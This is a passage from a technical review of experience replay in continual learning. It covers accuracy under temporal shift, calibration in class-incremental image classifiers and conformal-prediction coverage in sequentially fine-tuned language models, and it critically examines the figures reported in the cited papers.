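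A-GEM uses its stored examples only to remove part of an update and never trains on them. When the gradient on those examples agrees with the gradient on new data, A-GEM behaves exactly like fine-tuning. Wild-Time did not include ordinary replay.

### Results on later years

The table gives average performance over the test years, with standard deviations across three seeds in brackets. Mortality scores are ROC-AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The other scores are accuracies in per cent.

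| Task | ERM, training years | ERM | Fine-tuning | EWC | SI | A-GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 98.0 (1.4) | 79.5 (6.2) | 82.0 (1.5) | 80.1 (0.2) | 78.7 (3.8) | 81.0 (1.4) |
| FMoW-Time | 58.1 (0.2) | 54.1 (0.3) | 44.2 (0.6) | 44.0 (0.7) | 44.3 (1.0) | 44.1 (0.7) |
| Readmission | 73.0 (2.9) | 61.3 (3.5) | 62.2 (3.7) | 66.4 (0.1) | 62.6 (3.3) | 64.0 (0.1) |
| Mortality | 90.9 (0.6) | 72.9 (9.0) | 63.4 (1.9) | 62.1 (1.5) | 61.8 (0.6) | 61.8 (0.3) |
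| HuffPost | 79.4 (0.1) | 70.4 (1.2) | 69.6 (0.1) | 69.4 (1.0) | 70.5 (0.3) | 70.2 (0.5) |
| arXiv | 53.8 (0.2) | 45.9 (1.0) | 50.3 (0.4) | 50.4 (0.1) | 50.2 (0.4) | 50.3 (0.4) |

Yao and colleagues conclude that no method was consistently more robust than ERM, and the streaming protocol mostly led to the same conclusion.

The clearest gain is on arXiv, where all four continual-learning methods beat ERM by more than 4 points. Plain fine-tuning gained as much as the others, so the benefit must come from training on the years in order, which leaves the model best adapted to the most recent papers. The advantage over ERM also appeared with two other language models.

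Training in chronological order clearly hurt performance on FMoW-Time, where ERM led fine-tuning by about 10 points. Fine-tuning was already 10 points behind on held-out images from the training years, so the gap arose because it had learned the task less well, not because of distribution shift. On the mortality task, ERM's lead over fine-tuning is only about 1.8 standard errors because ERM's results varied so much between seeds.

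EWC's 5-point lead on readmission is hard to interpret because a method could gain accuracy on this task just by giving the more common answer more often. In a repeat with less training data, two other methods both scored 30.29% in their worst period with every seed, which suggests that they gave every patient the same answer. Giving every patient the opposite answer would have been right 69.7% of the time, more often than EWC.

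Comparing A-GEM with fine-tuning isolates the effect of the memory. On later years, the difference ranged from −1.6 to +1.8 points and averaged almost exactly zero. On held-out data from the training years, A-GEM scored only 0.7 points higher on average. It stored just 1,000 examples, about 7% of the Yearbook training set and 0.1% of the arXiv one. Because the memory barely helped even on data from the training years, this comparison is weak evidence about whether a better memory would help on future data.

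### Should remembering the past help with the future?

Yao and colleagues give reason to expect little from these methods, because most were designed to prevent forgetting, whereas Wild-Time tests models only on later data. Methods such as A-GEM that also aim to improve later learning had shown gains mainly on artificial task sequences. The researchers still included continual-learning methods because a model that accumulates knowledge over many periods might extrapolate better. For example, a model trained through several changes in fashion might rely less on hairstyles.

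The approximation behind relative transfer shows when each argument applies. Let $g_N$, $g_O$ and $g_F$ be the gradients on new, old and future data. Replacing some of the new examples in a batch with old ones makes the next step better for future data only if $g_F^\top g_O$ is larger than $g_F^\top g_N$. This is unlikely when conditions are moving steadily away from those in the old data. It becomes more likely when old conditions return, or when the model has already fitted the new data so closely that it can learn little more from them.

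### Replay at web scale

Two later benchmarks tested ordinary replay with much more data. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) trained CLIP models on images and captions that arrived year by year. One run used only each year's new data, while another replayed all earlier data with the same total computation. The table shows how often a model ranked the correct match first when pairing images with captions, averaged over years before and after each training point.

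| Training data | Past, no replay | Past, replay | Future, no replay | Future, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC (Flickr) | 42.2% | 66.4% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| RedCaps (Reddit) | 33.0% | 48.9% | 27.5% | 33.4% |
| DataComp, medium | 25.7% | 33.8% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| DataComp, large | 52.6% | 62.1% | 41.1% | 41.2% |
| DataComp, extra large | 63.1% | 70.7% | 56.8% | 57.1% |

Replay greatly improved results on past years in every case, but clearly improved those on future years only with the two small collections. With these collections, it also raised scores on the current year by about 10 points, so the models were better in general. Replay probably helped by adding variety, because training without it on few images per year, with a fixed amount of computation, means repeating the same images many times.

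At the largest scale of data and computation, replay added only 0.3 points on data from future years, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet from 66.5% to 71.6% and on a group of shifted versions of ImageNet from 54.2% to 58.8%. Replay can therefore improve accuracy on one kind of shifted data while barely changing results on another. The gain was about as large on the ordinary images as on the shifted ones, so it isn't evidence that replay specifically improves robustness.

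In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 3-billion-parameter language models and 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained each model at length on the first month, then on the later months one at a time. One replay schedule used older data for half of each month's training. Another divided the training equally among all months so far, so new data made up less than 1% by the end.

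The table shows log-perplexity minus that of a model trained on all the months together. Lower values are better. For web pages and documentation, log-perplexity is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token. For the maths and Stack Overflow answers, the researchers calculated the perplexity of each answer and then took the average.

| Test data | No replay | Half old data | Equal shares |
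|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, past months | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Web pages, future months | 0.145 | 0.151 | 0.164 |
| Maths answers, future | 0.013 | −0.011 | −0.022 |
| NumPy documentation, future | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| Stack Overflow answers, future | 0.142 | 0.158 | 0.176 |
| PyTorch documentation, future | 0.175 | 0.189 | 0.238 |

When half the training data was old, perplexity fell by about 7% on past web pages and rose by 0.6% on future pages. That rise was small but larger than the variation between repeated runs. EWC gave a worse tradeoff, lowering the past figure only to 0.055 and raising the future figure to 0.152.

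The averages combine opposite effects on different subjects. Replay helped with future maths answers and with NumPy, a software library from 1995, because the early web pages contained much of the relevant material. It hurt performance on PyTorch, first released in 2016, because many of the replayed pages were older than the library. This fits the gradient argument, in which the effect of replay depends on whether old or new examples better resemble the future test.

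Another approach is to reuse old models instead of old data. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried averaging saved weights and extrapolating their trend on four of the Wild-Time datasets and several language tasks. No method consistently beat the latest model. Slightly shrinking the latest model's weights was the only change that consistently did no worse.

### Calibration over time

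None of these results measures calibration separately. Wild-Time reports accuracy and ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk of death would leave it unchanged. TiC-CLIP reports accuracy and how often the correct match ranks first. Log-perplexity, like NLL in general, mixes calibration with discrimination.

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) measured calibration over time but did not test replay. Its credit-risk models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.071 to 0.081 on later data. Recalibrating with labels from the later period cut this to between 0.005 and 0.029, but a lender would not have those labels when making its decisions.

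Calibration error need not grow steadily with time. In one test in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), all three models of advert clicks predicted too few clicks on the first two days and too many on the fourth. This pattern did not recur when training ended a day later. An average over future periods could hide such reversals, so *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) tracks performance, including ECE, across nine yearly groups and measures how much it changes from year to year.

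Replay could improve or worsen calibration depending on whether a shift reverses or continues. Suppose a hospital's readmission rate is 10%, 12%, 14% and 16% in four successive years, and a model's average prediction matches the rate in its training data. Trained on the fourth year alone, the model predicts 16%. With replay, if half of the training data come equally from the first three years and the rest from the fourth, it predicts 14%. If the rate rises to 18% in the fifth year, replay doubles the error from 2 points to 4. If the rate had instead alternated between 10% and 16%, the predictions would still be 16% without replay and 14% with it, but the fifth year's rate would be 10%. Replay would then reduce the error from 6 points to 4.

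## Replay and calibration in image classifiers trained task by task

Unlike the studies of replay on future data, a group of studies on image classifiers separates calibration from accuracy. In most of these, the new data contain new classes instead of coming from later years. For example, a network learns to recognize two types of land in satellite images, then two more, and so on until it has to choose among all ten. Researchers call this class-incremental learning.

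The distribution shift here is between the latest training data, which come mostly or entirely from the newest classes, and the test data, which are new images of classes from every task so far. The tests measure whether a network stays accurate and calibrated on earlier tasks, but not how well it would perform on an unseen domain, such as images from a different satellite.

### Four streams of tasks

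Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, trained classifiers on four streams.

| Stream | Tasks | What each task adds | Replay buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 5 | Two digits | 2,000 examples |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 | Ten classes of object | 4,000 examples |
| EuroSAT | 5 | Two types of land in satellite images | 2,000 examples |
| Atari | 5 | One video game | 4,000 examples |

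In the Atari stream, the network receives four consecutive frames and predicts which move a trained game-playing program would make. The list of possible moves stays the same across games, but some moves are common in one game and absent from another.

The researchers compared three strategies. Naive training is plain sequential fine-tuning. Replay, unlike A-GEM, trains on its stored examples. DER++, a form of "dark experience replay", also stores the logits that the network gave each example when it entered the buffer. Its loss penalizes later departures from them:

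$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\, E\left[\lVert z - h(x) \rVert^2\right] + \beta\, L_{\text{buffer}}$$

Here $z$ stands for the stored logits and $h(x)$ for the current ones, and $L_{\text{new}}$ and $L_{\text{buffer}}$ are the usual classification losses on new and stored examples. The researchers also trained a network on all the tasks at once as a reference. The table shows accuracy and ECE over all tasks at the end of training, before any correction.

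| Stream | Naive, accuracy | Naive, ECE | Replay, accuracy | Replay, ECE | DER++, accuracy | DER++, ECE | Joint, accuracy | Joint, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 19.9% | 70.3% | 91.0% | 3.8% | 92.7% | 2.0% | 93.0% | 4.5% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 7.9% | 72.4% | 40.4% | 38.4% | 35.2% | 36.5% | 64.4% | 14.6% |
| EuroSAT | 19.8% | 76.6% | 80.6% | 11.1% | 77.4% | 11.3% | 91.5% | 4.5% |
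| Atari | 20.6% | 34.6% | 29.3% | 48.9% | 32.4% | 12.5% | 55.1% | 2.2% |

Replay greatly reduced ECE on the three image streams and raised it on Atari. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On Split CIFAR-100, this sum is 80% without replay and 79% with it. Replay halved ECE there by raising accuracy, while confidence apparently stayed the same. On Atari, the sum rises from 55% to 78%, although accuracy rises by only 9 points.

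### Bias toward the newest classes

Without replay, a network tends to give every image one of the newest labels. The newest two digits make up about a fifth of the Split MNIST test images, and naive training got 19.9% of the images right. The cause lies in the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ of class $k$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. While the network trains only on new classes, $y_k$ is 0 for every old class, so every example pushes the old classes' logits down. An image of an old class then gets a confident answer from among the new ones. Replay brings back examples with $y_k = 1$, which push those logits up again.

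A small replay buffer doesn't remove the bias toward the latest task. In *TriRE*, Vijayan, Bhat and colleagues (2023) divided CIFAR-100 into five tasks and stored 200 images. Both replay and DER++ still assigned most test images to the latest task. In *T-CIL*, Hwang, Kim and Whang (2025) used ten tasks and stored 2,000 images. By the last task, that leaves about 22 images of each old class, compared with about 450 of each new one.

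The bias also affects confidence. Serra and Buettner (2025) found in *DATS* that, with replay, average confidence was much higher on the latest task than on earlier ones. Accuracy is also higher on the latest task, so it isn't the worst calibrated. Yun, Choi and Han (2026) found in *MT-CC* that the gap between confidence and accuracy was generally larger on old tasks.

If the bias causes much of the miscalibration, correcting the new classes' logits should help. WA, one of the methods Hwang and colleagues tested, does this and also trains the network to match its old outputs. Its ECE on CIFAR-100 was 8.9%, compared with 27.7% for plain replay. EEIL, which also matches old outputs, had an ECE of 22.0%, so the logit correction probably accounts for much of WA's advantage. *CIFNet* (2025) instead stores the network's internal features for earlier images and uses them to train only the newly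 added outputs, which keeps those outputs from responding strongly to old classes.

### A small buffer seen many times

Replay could also cause overconfidence by making a network memorize the buffer. Suppose each task has 10,000 images, the network makes 50 passes over them, and every batch contains equal numbers of new and stored images. With a buffer of 200 images, the network would see each stored image 2,500 times during a single task.

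Hwang and colleagues found clear evidence that their network memorized the stored images. After ten CIFAR-100 tasks, it classified almost 100% of them correctly but did far worse on test images from the old tasks. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) had already proposed countering memorization by cropping, flipping or otherwise altering each stored image afresh every time the network trains on it.

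It is less clear that memorization raises confidence on new images. Yun and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet in ten tasks. They used plain replay and iCaRL, another replay method, with three buffer sizes.

| Stored images | Replay, accuracy | Replay, ECE | Sum | iCaRL, accuracy | iCaRL, ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 32.9% | 30.0% | 62.8% | 44.1% | 22.9% | 66.9% |
| 10,000 | 41.2% | 22.5% | 63.7% | 49.3% | 17.9% | 67.2% |
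| 20,000 | 49.5% | 16.4% | 65.9% | 54.2% | 12.9% | 67.2% |

The sum is slightly lower in the first row, whereas it should be highest there if memorizing a small buffer inflated confidence on test images. Calibration was worse with the smaller buffers because accuracy fell and confidence barely fell with it.

The data suggest an effect on confidence only in the Atari stream. Each game had about 160,000 training examples and the buffer held 4,000, a ratio of 40 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 on Split CIFAR-100. If batches held equal numbers of new and stored examples, the Atari network trained on each stored example 40 times for every pass over a new game. However, the streams differ in many other ways, and Li and colleagues did not vary the buffer size. Repeating the Atari experiment with larger buffers would test whether this repetition explains the effect.

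### Matching old outputs as well as labels

Repeatedly training on a stored image's label keeps raising the network's confidence. Training it to match the logits saved with the image limits this increase. If the network gave the correct class a probability of 80% when the image entered the buffer, the loss penalizes a later rise to 99%. On Atari, DER++, which uses stored logits, had an expected calibration error of 12.5%, compared with 48.9% for replay, though their accuracies were only 3 points apart.

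Jha, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *NPCL*, compared plain replay with DER, an earlier version of DER++ that matches only the stored logits.

| Dataset and buffer | Replay, accuracy | Replay, ECE | DER, accuracy | DER, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 images | 22.1% | 72.8% | 21.1% | 59.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 images | 25.4% | 69.6% | 25.2% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 200 images | 44.8% | 45.5% | 61.9% | 29.9% |
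| CIFAR-100, 5 images | 9.4% | 80.0% | 9.0% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 images | 9.7% | 80.1% | 11.0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 500 images | 22.1% | 64.6% | 36.6% | 24.8% |

The two methods are easiest to compare in the rows with 5 or 10 images, because they are about equally accurate there. DER's ECE is 14 to 34 points lower, so matching old outputs must have made the network less confident. With larger buffers, DER is also much more accurate, which would lower ECE by itself. The accuracies in those rows come from earlier papers, so they may not be from the same runs as the ECE figures.

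The advantage may depend on the buffer being small. With 2,000 or 4,000 stored examples, DER++ and replay differed in ECE by at most 2 points on Li and colleagues' image streams.

Jha and colleagues' method learns a probability distribution for each task and keeps it close to its earlier form. Its ECE was 21.0% on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images and 20.0% on CIFAR-100 with 500, both lower than DER's. On CIFAR-10, however, it has 1.7 times as many weights and takes about five times as long to make predictions.

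Vijayan and colleagues report that their method, TriRE, had a lower ECE on CIFAR-100 than the two methods they compared it with, but they show this in a diagram without giving the values. TriRE trains the network to match the outputs of a copy whose weights are a running average of its own, and it reserves some neurons for each task. Its accuracy was 43.9%, compared with 21.4% for replay and 29.6% for DER++, so its better calibration may simply reflect fewer mistakes.

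### Replayed calibration

Li and colleagues tried two ways of correcting confidence. The first was entropy regularization during training, which Roschewitz and colleagues later tested on real shifts. Combined with replay, it changed ECE by less than 2 points on every stream.

The second is post-hoc calibration after each task. Besides temperature scaling, the researchers used vector scaling, which gives each class's logit its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling, which can also mix the logits of different classes. Both can change the predicted class, so they could directly correct a bias toward recent classes.

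The researchers first fitted these calibrators only on validation data from the current task. Fitted this way, vector scaling raised ECE on Split CIFAR-100 with replay from 38.4% to 50.1%. Data from the current task are misleading because the network is most accurate on that task. Hwang and colleagues found that the difference between the best temperature for the newest task and the best temperature for all tasks together grew as tasks accumulated.

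Replayed calibration applies the idea of replay to the calibrator:

1. Set aside 10% or 20% of each task's training data for validation. The classifier never trains on these examples.
2. Train on the rest, along with the ordinary replay buffer if the strategy uses one.
3. Fit the calibrator on the current validation examples plus a buffer of validation examples from earlier tasks.
4. Add some of the current validation examples to that buffer, then start the next task with the calibrator still in place.

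The table shows ECE for networks trained with replay. The last column gives joint training with vector scaling, as a target.

| Stream | No calibration | Vector scaling, current task | Vector scaling, replayed | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 3.8% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 38.4% | 50.1% | 26.0% | 5.8% |
| EuroSAT | 11.1% | 15.1% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Atari | 48.9% | 34.8% | 13.8% | 1.4% |

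Replaying the calibration data closed between 54% and 82% of the gap between the second and last columns of results. On Split MNIST, it mostly undid harm the calibrator had caused. Compared with no calibration, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 46.8% on Split CIFAR-100 and from 80.6% to 85.0% on EuroSAT, and fell slightly on the other two streams. Replayed calibration lowered ECE in 34 of the researchers' 36 comparisons with the same calibrator fitted on the current task alone, although they write that it always helps.

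Some low ECE figures come from very inaccurate networks. With replayed temperature scaling, ECE on Split CIFAR-100 fell to 14.6%, but accuracy fell from 40.4% to 15.3%. The fitted temperature could affect accuracy because it stayed in the network during training on the next task and altered what the network learned.

Serra and Buettner tested replayed calibration separately, using temperature scaling, which left accuracy unchanged. Replayed calibration cut average ECE on CIFAR-100 from 35.6% to 10.0%, whereas fitting the temperature on the current task left it at 35.4%. On blood-cell images, replayed calibration cut ECE from 16.5% to 9.9%. *Continual Calibration*, a 2026 paper, applies a similar idea to language models.

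### One temperature for old and new classes

A single temperature that suits the old classes makes the network underconfident on the new ones. In Serra and Buettner's tests, replayed calibration raised ECE on the newest task by 6.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 12.5 points on the blood cells. A hospital that had just added a rare cell type to its classifier would get worse confidence estimates for that type, even though the average improved.

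Serra and Buettner instead vary the temperature with the distance between a class's features and those of the newest classes. This lowered average ECE on CIFAR-100 to 7.6% and slightly improved calibration on the newest task. But their method estimates one distance for a whole test set, so it needs test images to be grouped by task.

Setting aside old examples for calibration also leaves fewer for training. When Hwang and colleagues reserved a quarter of the memory for validation, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 53.6%, compared with 56.3% when they trained on all of it. Their alternative, T-CIL, alters the stored training images just enough to make the network misclassify some of them, then fits a temperature on the altered images. It uses real validation data from the newest task to decide how large the alterations should be. It pushes old images toward the most similar class and new images toward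 the least similar one, which produces more errors on old classes, as in the real tests. ECE was 5.7% with T-CIL, compared with 16.3% for a temperature fitted on the newest task.

Yun and colleagues added a small network that chooses between two temperatures for each image. Its inputs include the total probability on old classes and the difference between the two largest logits. In their tests on CIFAR-100, this gave an ECE of 4.5%, compared with 6.0% for T-CIL and 5.9% for using the true task labels to choose a separate temperature for each task. The best temperature therefore varies within tasks as well as between them.

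A better calibrator can reduce ECE more than a larger buffer can. On ImageNet, a network with 5,000 stored images had an ECE of 12.6% after calibration with the two-temperature method, compared with 16.4% for an uncalibrated network with 20,000 stored images. The larger buffer still makes the network more accurate.

### Unseen image domains

No published study seems to have measured how replay affects calibration in image domains absent from training. Yun and colleagues used ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, but they also trained on it. Jha and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images from CIFAR-100 classes. Its repeated predictions varied more on these images than on familiar ones, but they did not report the same test for plain replay.

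*CLOFAI* (2025) comes closest. It trains a classifier to tell real images from fakes as new types of image generator appear. With 100 stored images per task, the classifier's accuracy on generator types it had not yet trained on ranged from 50.0% to 60.7%. After training on four types, its accuracy on the fifth, diffusion models, was only 51.6%. Storing 500 images per task instead of 100 changed accuracy on unseen types by less than a percentage point after the second task. These replay results include only accuracy, so they don't show whether the classifier's confidence also fell to near 50% on the fakes it couldn't recognize.

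## Replay and coverage in language models fine-tuned task by task

In most of the tests on image classifiers, replay reduced calibration error on old tasks mainly by making the networks more accurate. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) found that replay in language models preserved most of the accuracy on old tasks but did much less for uncertainty estimates. They judged those estimates mainly by coverage, which is the share of test cases whose true label is in the model's prediction set (a short list of candidate labels).

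### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual recipe:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled calibration examples that the model has not trained on.
2. Score each one by $s = 1 - \hat{p}(y \mid x)$, one minus the probability the model gave to the true label.
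3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate. This score is the threshold $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new case, put every label with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$ into the set.

With 200 calibration examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 181st smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 give a set with one label, and probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 give a set with two.

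The guarantee comes from ranking. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined order. It lands in the first 181 with probability 181/201, or just over 90%. In general, when no scores are tied,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where $C(X)$ is the prediction set. This holds for any model, even one whose probabilities are noise, because a worse model simply gets larger sets. It is also only an average. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a method could reach 90% by always covering one group, which makes up 90% of the population, and never covering anyone else.

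### Why an old threshold fails

The ranking argument holds only if the same model produces the calibration scores and the new score. Developers who fine-tune a model but keep its old threshold lose the guarantee, and coverage can then fall in two different ways.

The model may become overconfident. Suppose it answers 64% of three-way questions correctly, and its prediction sets reach 90% coverage because many contain two labels. After more training, it is right 62% of the time but puts nearly all the probability on its top label. The other labels no longer reach the cut-off for inclusion, so coverage drops to about 62%.

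The model may also become less confident. Suppose a sentiment classifier is right on 95 of 100 reviews and gives the true label a probability of at least 0.70 on 90 of them, so a cut-off of 0.70 gives 90% coverage. After training on another task, it is right on 93 reviews, but only 61 of the true labels still reach 0.70. Accuracy has fallen by two points and coverage has fallen to 61%. On the other 32 reviews that it gets right, the prediction set is empty because no label reaches the cut-off. A new cut-off just above 0.50 could restore 90% coverage without changing the model.

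Users would notice empty sets even without knowing the right answers, whereas an overconfident model's small sets would look reassuring. Set sizes would therefore show which fault a model has, but Shihab and colleagues report coverage without them.

Their theory separates two sources of lost coverage. Let $F_\theta^P(q)$ be the share of cases from data source $P$ whose true label scores at most $q$ under a model with weights $\theta$, which is the coverage at threshold $q$. If developers fitted $q_1$ with model $\theta_1$ on data $P_1$ and now use it with $\theta_k$ on $P_k$, then

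$$(1-\alpha) - F_{\theta_k}^{P_k}(q_1) \;\le\; \underbrace{M L_s\, d(\theta_1,\theta_k)}_{\text{change in the model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{TV}(P_1,P_k)}_{\text{change in the data}}$$

$d$ measures how far the weights have moved, $L_s$ limits how fast scores can change with the weights, and $M$ limits how many scores can lie near the threshold. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two data sources assign to the same event. When a model returns to an old task whose data are unchanged, the last term is zero, and all of the coverage loss comes from changes in the model. The inequality can't be used to predict the size of that loss, because $L_s$ and $M$ are unknown for a large network.

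*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a paper on monitoring document-retrieval systems, also lists reusing the old model's threshold with a new model as a failure mode. Doing so would require a separate bound on how much the scores can change.

### Coverage after a sequence of tasks

Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models, two Llama-3 models and Mistral 7B. The five models have 410 million to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on seven sequences of mainly classification and multiple-choice tasks, using three seeds. They made three passes over each task's data and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA).

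One sequence rotates through six tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-understanding tests (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Another moves between news topics, from politics to health. A "mixed" sequence alternates between legal questions, exam questions of rising difficulty and news topics. An eighth sequence, on writing code, is exploratory.

With the old thresholds, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points across the seven main sequences. In the most striking case, coverage for Llama-3 8B fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

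The sequence of exam questions in five bands of rising difficulty is a curriculum. Its average accuracy loss was 5.2 points, close to the average of about 5.6 for all seven sequences. Without a comparison to the same bands in reverse or random order, this result doesn't show whether starting with easy questions helps.

### What replay preserved

The fullest comparison of methods uses Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence. The losses below are in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

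| Method | What it does | Accuracy loss | Coverage loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing to prevent forgetting | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| SI | Penalizes changes to important weights | 4.6 | 29.7 |
| EWC | Penalizes changes to important weights | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | Matches the old model's outputs on new inputs | 3.8 | 27.9 |
| PackNet | Reserves some weights for each task | 3.5 | 30.2 |
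| Replay, 1% of old data | Trains on stored examples | 3.2 | 25.3 |
| A-GEM | Uses stored examples to adjust updates | 2.9 | 24.6 |
| O-LoRA | Keeps each task's added weights in separate directions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| DualPrompt | Learns prompts instead of changing the model | 2.1 | 23.4 |
| CODA-Prompt | Learns prompts instead of changing the model | 2.0 | 22.9 |
| Replay, 5% of old data | Trains on stored examples | 1.7 | 22.8 |

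Replay with 5% of the old data removed 80% of the accuracy loss but only 31% of the coverage loss. It did best on both measures, although its coverage lead over the two prompt methods was well within the variation between seeds. Raising the share of stored data from 1% to 5% recovered another 1.5 points of accuracy and 2.5 points of coverage.

Methods that preserved more accuracy generally preserved more coverage too. Across the ten methods other than plain fine-tuning, the correlation between accuracy loss and coverage loss is 0.89. But a straight line fitted to those ten points predicts a coverage loss of about 18 points even for a method that loses no accuracy.

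A likely reason is that replay trains the model to give the right label a high probability on stored examples, but does not keep that probability where it was when the threshold was fitted. A model can still rank the right label first after all its scores have changed. Learning without forgetting tries to preserve the old outputs, but only on inputs from the new task. Storing old logits with the old examples, as DER++ does for image classifiers, would test this explanation more directly, but Shihab and colleagues did not try it. Their replay also uses only examples from earlier fine-tuning tasks, not text from pre-training.

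### Refitting the threshold

Shihab and colleagues propose a remedy called calibration replay, which does not change the model. For each task, they keep 200 labelled examples that the model never trains on. After every update, they score all the stored examples with the current model and fit a new threshold for each task. The method resembles what Li, Piccoli and colleagues did with the probabilities of image classifiers.

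On the mixed sequence, the coverage loss fell from 33.1 points to 1.8. A single threshold fitted on pooled examples from all tasks left a loss of 5.6 points. Pooling guarantees 90% coverage only for the mixture of tasks. If an easy task and a hard one are equally common, a shared threshold might cover 98% of the easy cases and 82% of the hard ones. For the same reason, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibrating each group separately when every group needs its own guarantee.

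The remaining 1.8 points may be no more than chance. The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, and any particular set of 200 gives coverage a little above or below the target. For $n$ calibration examples, Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of that coverage as

$$\text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

With $n = 200$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The last row of the table shows the average absolute difference from 90% that the formula implies.

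| Stored examples per task | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported coverage loss, in points | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average distance from 90% by chance | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The values in the two rows are similar in size, but the reported losses fall faster. Shihab and colleagues attribute the fast decline to the smoothness of the scores. Smoothness can't explain the part of the decline due to chance, because the Beta distribution is the same for every model as long as no scores are tied. The loss should also have been close to zero at every buffer size if shortfalls and overshoots cancelled in the average, so the reported figures presumably count deviations some other way.

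Shihab and colleagues say that calibration replay needs less than 1% of the memory of ordinary replay, but the size of their training sets contradicts this. They compare 1,600 stored examples over eight tasks with roughly 100,000 for replay at 1% of the training data. Each task has 10,000 training examples, so replay at 1% would store only 800 examples over the eight tasks. Calibration replay stores twice as many, though less than half of the 4,000 that replay at 5% would store.

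The comparison of methods also lists an accuracy loss of 1.9 points for calibration replay. Changing a threshold does not change any prediction, so the loss should equal the 8.3 points of plain fine-tuning, and another table lists a loss of 8 points for this model and sequence. The 1.9 may come from combining calibration replay with another method. Shihab and colleagues report that adding calibration replay to any of the ten methods preserved that method's accuracy and brought the coverage loss within two points. Developers can therefore use ordinary replay for accuracy and a refitted threshold for coverage.

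Refitting the thresholds also made task order matter less. When Pythia-1.4B was fine-tuned on the GLUE tasks in five random orders, the standard deviation of the coverage loss was 4.1 points with the old thresholds and 0.3 with the new ones. Some of the 4.1 points may come from ordinary variation between runs, which was typically 1 to 3 points.

### How much worse than the accuracy loss?

Shihab and colleagues report that coverage fell about 3.4 ± 0.5 times as much as accuracy on average. Dividing the mean coverage loss of 20.6 points by the mean accuracy loss of about 5.6 points gives 3.7. Both figures could be correct, since the average of the ratios need not equal the ratio of the averages.

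A larger problem is that accuracy had little room to fall for some of the models. Pythia-1.4B started at 0.30 on MNLI, which has three classes, and 0.39 on QNLI, which has two, while guessing would give about 0.33 and 0.50. On CoLA and MRPC it started no higher than it would have by always giving the more common label, which is correct for 69% and 68% of the development examples, according to the class counts in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023). Conformal prediction gives coverage near 90% even for a model this weak, so coverage had far more room to fall than accuracy did.

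The QNLI score of 39% on 2,000 test examples is about ten standard errors below the 50% expected from random guessing, and reversing every answer would have raised it to 61%. Something may have gone wrong in the prompts or the scoring.

The Llama-3 8B results don't depend on the Pythia scores and are better evidence. On the mixed sequence, the ratio of coverage loss to accuracy loss is 4.0 without protection and 13.4 with 5% replay. Replay reduced both losses, but the ratio rose because accuracy loss fell proportionally more. The ratio is therefore a poor way to judge a method, and the two losses are more useful separately.

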